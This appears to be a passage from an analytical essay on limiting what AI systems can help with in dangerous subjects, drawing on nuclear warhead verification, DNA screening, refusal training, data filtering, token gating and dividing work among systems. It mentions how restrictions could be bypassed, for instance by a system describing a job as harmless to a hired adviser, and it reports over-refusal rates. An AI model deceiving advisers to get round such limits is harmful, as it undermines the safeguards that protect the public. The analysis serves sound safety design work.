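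*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, an earlier conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts a large random number of marbles in each pair, the same number in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If both buckets hold 419, the bags match, but Bob can't tell whether each bag held 7 marbles or 70, because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference between the bags, there would have been only a one in ten chance that Bob left that pair for last.

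The version for warheads uses neutrons in place of marbles. Neutrons pass through some parts of an object more easily than others, so a set of detectors behind it would normally record an image. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection might work:

1. The inspectors select a reference warhead that they have reason to trust, and the host presents other objects that it claims are identical.
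2. With the inspectors out of the room, the host exposes several sets of detectors to neutrons. Each set now holds the negative of the image that the reference would produce.
3. The inspectors choose an angle. The host brings out the sets it prepared for that angle, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use with which object.
4. The two sides send the same agreed quantity of neutrons through each object into its detectors.
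5. They count what each detector has recorded in total. If the object matches the reference, every detector shows about the same number, as if there had been nothing in the way.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000. A detector behind a thick part of the reference would record 300 neutrons, so the host preloads it with 700. A detector behind a thin part would record 600, so the host preloads it with 400. After a genuine object is tested, both detectors show about 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about the 300 or the 600. They learn nothing from the random variation in the counts either, because its size depends only on the total.

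If a fake lets through 350 neutrons at the thick part, that detector shows 1,050. Chance typically moves a count of 1,000 by about 32 (its square root), so the inspectors could not be sure the item was fake. With ten times as many neutrons, the detector would show 10,500 instead of the expected 10,000, and chance would typically move the count by only about 100. Inspectors can therefore detect smaller differences by measuring for longer.

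A dishonest host could prepare a negative of the fake and hope that the inspectors pair the two. The random choice in step 3 guards against this, because a host with one reference and one fake has only an even chance of escaping detection in a single round. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five, since a cheat would escape detection five times in a row only once in 32 attempts.

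For a larger group, Philippe and colleagues show that the chance of escaping detection in one round is at most

1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of objects, including the reference, and *β* is the chance that a mismatched object and negative pass by accident. With ten objects and a *β* of 0.1, this is 0.19. Cheating is also risky for the host's secrets. If an object and its negative don't match, the detectors show a partial image of the difference, so the guarantee of secrecy covers only an honest host.

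### What the experiments achieved

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea with cubes of aluminium and steel under a cover, using seven detectors, one angle and one neutron energy. An object identical to the reference gave an even result, which revealed nothing about the arrangement of the cubes. The test easily caught three of four fakes: one with the pattern reversed, one with a steel cube added and one with a steel cube missing. In the fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. A genuine object would give a result at least as uneven as this fake's about 1.3 per cent of the time, so inspectors would have caught it with a rejection threshold of 5 per cent but not 1 per cent. The team recommended a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

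The choice of what to measure is a more serious limitation. Vavrek and colleagues point out that the neutron images in the original proposal can't distinguish isotopes (varieties of the same element) and sometimes can't distinguish elements. A fake with the right shape and a well-chosen substitute material might pass. Philippe and colleagues suggest measuring at several neutron energies, but their experiment used only one.

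Vavrek and colleagues at MIT tested a different method that can distinguish isotopes. High-energy X-rays pass through the object and into a foil whose composition only the host knows. The inspectors see the signal from the foil, which depends on both the object and the foil. Suppose the object lets through half of the rays at some energy and the foil turns 40 per cent of those into a signal, giving 20 per cent. An object that let through a quarter, with a foil twice as responsive, would also give 20 per cent. The inspectors can't tell which combination produced the signal, but if the foil stays the same, they can tell whether two objects give the same signal.

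The team used depleted uranium in the stand-ins for real warheads and lead in the fakes, and could tell them apart with high confidence in a realistic time. Unlike the neutron method, theirs shows inspectors a disguised measurement instead of just a yes or no, which they acknowledge is a disadvantage. The method is therefore not strictly zero-knowledge, and it is uncertain how much someone could learn from the data. The host can add more plates of unknown thickness to make the disguise harder to remove.

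Later work extended the comparison to other kinds of measurement. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes an experiment that compared objects with a reference from three angles and was sensitive to both isotopes and shape. MIT's tests with neutron beams used molybdenum and tungsten in place of plutonium, according to I-Connect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, reported a Sandia National Laboratories system that uses the neutrons an object emits on its own. Each of these experiments demonstrates part of an inspection. The Princeton and MIT experiments used harmless or simplified substitutes, so they can't show how the methods would perform on a real warhead whose owner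 was determined to cheat.

These methods show only that one object matches another, so if the reference is a fake, every matching fake will pass. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that inspectors could arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and take a warhead from a missile on active duty as the reference. This is persuasive because a country that put dummies on its working missiles would be weakening its own defences. But the inspectors must make sure that nobody swaps the reference before the test. Vavrek and colleagues leave open how to establish a trustworthy reference, since a full answer would depend on classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

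### Lists of dangerous DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem with screening lists. Many compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and look into the customer if something matches. Governments publish the names of the organisms they regulate, so that part of the list is not secret. A more precise list, especially one that included hazards few people had noticed, would be an attention hazard because readers could use it to choose what to order.

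*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a service that checks orders against a list of hazardous sequences without showing the list to DNA synthesis companies or the orders to the service. The company's software splits an order into short pieces and disguises each one. Several independent computers, each holding only part of a secret key, then transform the disguised pieces. The software removes the disguise and compares the result with a database whose entries were transformed the same way.

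A small example shows the arithmetic, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Suppose a piece of the order becomes the number 3. The software raises 3 to a random power, say 2, and sends the key holders 9. They raise 9 to their secret power, say 4, and get 6,561, which leaves a remainder of 6. The software undoes its step by raising 6 to the sixth power, which leaves 12. The key holders would have got the same number directly from 3, because 3⁴ is 81, which leaves a remainder of 12. If the database contains a 12, the piece is on the list. The check doesn't reveal the 3 to the key holders or the secret power to the company. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards.

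This hides the list from someone who steals the database, but each match still reveals to the person asking that a particular sequence is on it. The service's operator therefore has to control who may ask and how often. A secret list is also hard for outsiders to correct. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, offers a screening tool with public code, which other scientists can examine for mistakes. Secrecy is most useful for entries that would tell an expert something new, and it prevents the most scrutiny when entries are already common knowledge.

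### When a comparison can replace knowledge

Warhead inspectors can do their job without knowing what a warhead should look like, because they compare it with the reference instead of a specification. A DNA company can recognise a dangerous order without a readable list for much the same reason. The procurement clause partly fits too, since it describes a part well enough to find a replacement. In each case somebody else has already decided the right answer, and the checker only needs to know whether the new item matches it.

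Separating requirements from methods does not work when the target itself is secret. A list of a warhead's attributes describes the warhead, and defenders could not learn what to watch for from the bird flu papers unless the papers described it. Removing the methods from such a document leaves the most sensitive part in place. Export controls work without a trusted reference only because governments publish the targets and control the goods.

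A comparison also covers only the properties someone measures. Suppose the dairy has a valve that has worked for ten years and orders ten more like it. A system with no information about valves could compare weights, dimensions and flow rates and reject any that differ. It could still accept a valve made of the wrong steel, just as the neutron images could miss a change of isotope. Someone has to know which differences matter, though that person can set up the comparison once and leave the checking to others.

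For a developer, this means that removing evaluative knowledge from a system gives little protection against a user who already has a good sample and wants more. That user can supply the sample as a reference, and the system needs only general skill at measuring and comparing. A user who wants the product for the first time has no sample and probably can't get one they have reason to trust. They have to rely on the buyer's other substitutes for expertise or find a system that has evaluative knowledge of the product.

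### Whether AI developers count troubleshooting as dangerous help

A comparison can show that a delivery is wrong, but not why. AI developers already treat skill at diagnosis as a warning sign.

They do so mostly in their tests, because the thresholds in their safety policies describe what a person could achieve with a model's help. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at meaningful help that enables novices to create known threats. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar threshold in 2025, covering significant help for people with basic technical training to "create/obtain" and deploy such weapons. Neither threshold named troubleshooting, but help with it would count under both if it made enough difference. Anthropic's word "obtain" is also broad enough to include ordering the work from others. Both companies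 revise these policies often, so the wording is not a settled standard.

OpenAI developed TroubleshootingBench to judge how close a model is to the threshold. Scientists wrote down laboratory procedures they had used, and the models had to identify what had gone wrong when someone introduced an error. OpenAI and Anthropic have also used questions about practical laboratory problems from the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025). Expert virologists with internet access answered 22.1 per cent of questions in their own specialities correctly, while the best model at the time scored 43.8 per cent. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason not to treat such scores as a measure of practical help.

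These tests measure whether a model can fix problems in work the user is doing, not whether it can write a specification, choose between suppliers or decide whether to accept a delivery. Anthropic has come closer to testing those skills with trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a model's help, and graders scored the plans. A high score still wouldn't show whether the model could recognise that a supplier had sent something useless.

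## What a designer can withhold and what each choice costs

A developer whose model can troubleshoot dangerous work has to decide what to do about that ability. Suppose the developer is building a system to help dairies with refrigeration, pipework, cleaning and milk testing, and wants to restrict one subject, steel pressure vessels, which stand in here for a dangerous one. The developer could withhold nothing and train the system to refuse. It could withhold only the methods, such as how to prepare and weld a joint. It could withhold both the methods and the detailed criteria for judging the work, such as test pressures and the largest acceptable flaw, but leave the system able to recognise an order for a pressure vessel. Or it could withhold the whole subject.

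| What the developer withholds | Specify a vessel? | Choose a supplier? | Accept or reject the result? | Diagnose a failure? | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, unless it refuses | Yes, unless it refuses | Yes, unless it refuses | Yes, unless it refuses | Whatever it refuses by mistake |
| Methods | Yes | Mostly | Yes | In part | Help with making and repairing vessels |
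| Methods and fine criteria | In outline | By price and references | Only against a standard or sample that someone supplies | Rarely | Also reviews of designs, inspection reports and test results |
| The whole subject | Only by copying a document | By price and references | As above, but less reliably | No | Also safety warnings and some help with neighbouring subjects |

These entries are inferences from the evidence on buyers and on filtering, not the results of a test.

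If the developer withholds nothing, safety depends on the system refusing the right requests. Because this choice doesn't assume that judging work can be separated from doing it, it suits a developer who thinks the two are inseparable but still wants a system that can check work in the subject.

A designer who withholds only the methods assumes that they can be separated from the rest of the knowledge, and that the system's judgement is either harmless or worth the risk. Like a competent buyer, the system could write the dairy's specification, calculate the wall thickness and compare a weld report with the standard, but it would be weakest at diagnosis.

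A developer who also withholds the criteria assumes that a system needs less knowledge to recognise a subject than to judge work in it. Such a system could tell the dairy that a closed steam tank needs an approved inspector, but not whether the inspector's report looked right.

Withholding the whole subject fits two of the three answers: that both kinds of knowledge are dangerous, and that there is nothing separate to withhold. But it removes knowledge that keeps people safe. If a dairy asked for help fitting a tight lid to a steam tank, the system might plan the job without mentioning that the tank could explode.

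### What refusal costs

Training a model to refuse hazardous questions can make it much less useful. *Mark, Don't Erase* trained Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters, on 500 refusals of hazardous biology questions and about 7,000 ordinary examples. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 79.2 to 1.9 per cent, but its average score on ordinary questions about biology, virology and non-scientific subjects also fell, from 79.7 to 47.9 per cent. It refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions.

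Refusal training need not always lower scores this much. The results varied widely between three runs, and the score of Phi-4, another model with 14 billion parameters, fell less on the ordinary questions, from 73.2 to 59.5 per cent. A commercial developer could also use many more training examples, including borderline questions that the model should answer.

### Whether a system can refuse what it does not know

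Removing a subject from a model's training data need not make the model worse at refusing requests about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest medical models to refuse medical questions in one sentence and answer other requests normally, then tested each on new examples of both. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one.

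The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. It rarely refused ordinary requests when the models had to produce only a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, so the form of the task may explain part of its poor performance.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues filtered toxic documents out of web text with varying strictness and trained models on what remained. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data were the least likely to generate toxic text but also the worst at identifying it. Models were best at identifying toxic text when the researchers had instead removed the least toxic documents from the training data.

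Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models on a fixed amount of clean text and added posts from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abuse, up to 25 per cent of the data. As the share of 4chan posts rose, the models became steadily better at detecting toxicity. They also became easier to steer away from toxic language after training.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It represents each concept as a direction in its activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept *i* as

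*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over every other concept *j*

where *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are vectors of length one. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. Three concepts spread evenly in a plane, with their lines 60 degrees apart, each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are only 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94. A model can then detect or suppress the third concept with little effect on the others. In a small artificial experiment, the entanglement of a rare type of sequence fell as the team put more of it in the training data.

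Rathi and Radford argue that their result doesn't contradict this work. Their filtered models could refuse medical questions by detecting unfamiliar words. But toxic text mostly uses words that also appear in the harmless sentences a model was trained on, so the model has to recognize toxicity from how the writer uses them.

The dangerous part of a useful subject may be more like toxicity than medicine, in that unfamiliar words would be a poor warning of it. *Mark, Don't Erase* points out that hazardous and benign biology share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so a system built for benign biology would know most of the words in a dangerous request. A developer who wants to withhold the criteria but keep recognition would probably have to teach recognition separately or use a screening model.

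### What filtering costs

Filtering dual-use biology or medicine out of the training data reduced language models' performance only slightly, but filtering out toxic text reduced it more. When Longpre and colleagues removed the most toxic 39 per cent of their data, average scores on question-answering tests fell by 2.7 points. Part of that fall may be due to having less text to train on.

Withholding part of a subject is harder than withholding all of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behaviour. This favours withholding the whole subject over withholding only the methods, or the methods and criteria. For example, one paragraph in a welding manual may give the largest acceptable flaw, the reason for that limit and a way to avoid the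 flaw. A filter that removes the paragraph to withhold the method also removes the criterion.

Rathi and Radford's document filter flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged documents were of average length, the filter unnecessarily removed about 9 per cent of the training text. It also missed medical tokens in many other documents, since about 77 per cent of all documents contained some. Filtering individual tokens is more precise, but their token filter sorts text by subject, not by whether it teaches someone to do the work or to judge it.

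A developer also has to decide early whether to filter the training data. In models with up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Adding the missing material later is easier. The developer can train a filtered model further on that material and offer the full version to trusted users.

A model may be able to infer what even a thorough filter has removed from its training data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image models still produced unsafe pictures after training on data without any images the filter had labelled unsafe. It attributes this to the models' ability to combine safe elements into something unsafe. The rate of unsafe pictures was 9.6 per cent with a safer text encoder, the part that interprets the request, and 23.1 per cent with real training images instead of synthetic ones. Filtering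 had a negligible effect on image quality. Further training on only safe images raised the unsafe rate in every condition.

Assembling a picture from familiar parts is easier than assembling a working technical method, so these rates are weak evidence about engineering or biology. The filtered biology models also did not regain their missing facts from ordinary text. The image results are most relevant to a system that has all the surrounding science and lacks only a narrow set of methods.

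### What the system can read and whom it can pay

A system can acquire the missing criteria while it is running. A user may paste in a standard, or the system may find one through search or hire an inspector and ask. A system that knows nothing about pressure vessels but can read any welding manual may be nearly as capable as one that lacks only some of the methods. Whatever the developer withholds, the protection therefore also depends on what the system can read and whom it can pay.

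The effect of a hired adviser is easy to see with the earlier invented figures for work that is for sale. There, the actor checks the work correctly with a probability of 0.1 alone and 0.8 with good judgement. If *q* is the chance that a restricted system finds a competent adviser who agrees to help, the chance of success is

0.9 × 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.7*q*)

This is 0.081 if no adviser will help, about 0.36 if *q* is one half, and 0.648 if the system always finds an adviser who will. In the last case, withholding the criteria achieves nothing. *q* would be close to 1 for a dairy with a lawful order, and usually lower for somebody ordering an illegal product, because an adviser may ask questions or call the police. But the system could raise *q* by describing the job as something harmless.

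In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Oxford researcher Eric Drexler states that restricting resources and information at an AI system's boundaries constrains what it can do. For a system that commissions work, this could mean limiting its document sources and requiring a person to approve each new payee. But if these limits keep a dairy's agent from looking up a standard or paying an inspector, it can't do much of the buyer's job.

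A developer that keeps the weights private can also control who supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database on the restricted subject only when it is working for a trusted user. Rathi and Radford think filtering would also help even if a very capable model could work around the gaps, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, giving monitoring software more text to examine.

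### Keeping the knowledge behind a gate

Instead of removing knowledge, a developer can control when the system uses it, as with the special marker in *Mark, Don't Erase*, without which the model refuses. The paper, from July 2026, calls this method Token Inoculation. The team trained the model in two stages:

1. Software scores each sentence in a collection of biology papers by how closely its wording resembles a set of hazard-related keywords. It puts the marker before the sentences with high scores, about 40 per cent of the total, and the model trains on the marked text.
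2. The model trains on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker before each answer. It also trains on 500 of the same questions without the marker, each followed by a refusal.

Without the marker, Qwen2.5-14B's score on the hazardous test fell from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent, while its average on ordinary questions fell only from 79.7 to 74.2. The model refused 33 of the 166 virology questions, compared with 97 after refusal training alone.

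The gate was less precise when the models had to write answers instead of choosing from a list. The gated model refused 87.9 per cent of hazardous questions but also 30.1 per cent of ordinary virology questions. A model with refusal training alone refused 48.2 per cent of the ordinary questions.

Unlearning with RMU had a different drawback. That model almost never refused, and it gave wrong answers to 91.2 per cent of the hazardous questions. At least one of three AI judges found practical hazardous detail in 13.8 per cent of its responses, compared with 6.9 per cent for the gated model. Wrong answers are also bad for lawful users, who might act on them, whereas a dairy that gets a refusal at least knows to ask somebody else.

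The team also tested whether a model refuses more precisely when it knows more. They varied the share of correct answers among the 2,000 marked examples from 30 to 100 per cent and measured

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on ordinary questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refuses 20 per cent of ordinary questions and 80 per cent of hazardous ones has a selectivity of 0.75. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge behind the marker tended to be more selective (rank correlation 0.54). This is moderate evidence that a model needs knowledge of a subject to refuse only its dangerous part. This finding is compatible with the medical results, where the models had to refuse a whole subject.

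Gating, like ordinary refusal, restricts both judging and doing, so it doesn't depend on being able to separate them. If the operator opens the gate for a user, that user gets both. The low score on the hazardous multiple-choice test suggests that the closed gate restricts choosing between answers as well as producing them, but the team did not ask the model to judge a finished piece of work.

The paper acknowledges that someone could get round the gate. The method also assumes that attackers don't have the weights, so an open-weight model would need other defences. The keyword score is a rough guide to danger, and a developer who wants to draw the line elsewhere currently has to mark the text again and retrain the model.

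### Dividing the work among systems

A developer could also give specification, production and checking to separate systems. Drexler proposes organising large tasks this way in a later essay, *The Open Agency Model*. Some AI systems would suggest plans, others would criticise them to help people choose, and others would carry out the chosen plan within a budget and schedule.

Drexler's proposal divides roles without withholding any knowledge. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that a highly capable model could fill any role. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) similarly states that limiting a system's task does not require limiting its knowledge of the world. Drexler's main concern is AI systems that pursue goals of their own, but the report also lists the possibility that AI services could empower bad actors.

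To guard against misuse, a developer could divide the work among several systems and give each only the knowledge its role requires. One system would know how to specify a pressure vessel, another would know about suppliers and contracts, and a third would compare test results with the specification. None of them could commission a vessel alone, and a thief who stole one set of weights would get only part of the ability. This approach assumes that the ability to judge work can be separated from the ability to do it. Withholding only the methods relies on the same assumption.

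One commenter on the essay objected that choosing between proposals adds little information. Even picking the best of four billion proposals would supply only about 32 bits, since 2³² is about 4.3 billion, while a single proposal may contain thousands. The commenter thought repeated feedback would contribute far more. A developer worried about misuse could therefore limit the checking system's answers to "pass" or "fail", which would give the user at most one bit per delivery. But the dairy would then lose the explanation it needs to get a leaking vessel repaired.

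Another commenter warned that a group of systems can behave badly even if each one is safe. A user can misuse the systems without any collusion among them, by carrying the specification from one to the next. Drexler's 2019 argument that collusion among advanced AI systems can readily be avoided therefore doesn't rule out this misuse. Dividing the work can also hide its purpose, since a checking system may receive only a list of measurements. The operator therefore needs a person or system with access to the whole order and enough knowledge of the restricted subject to recognise it.
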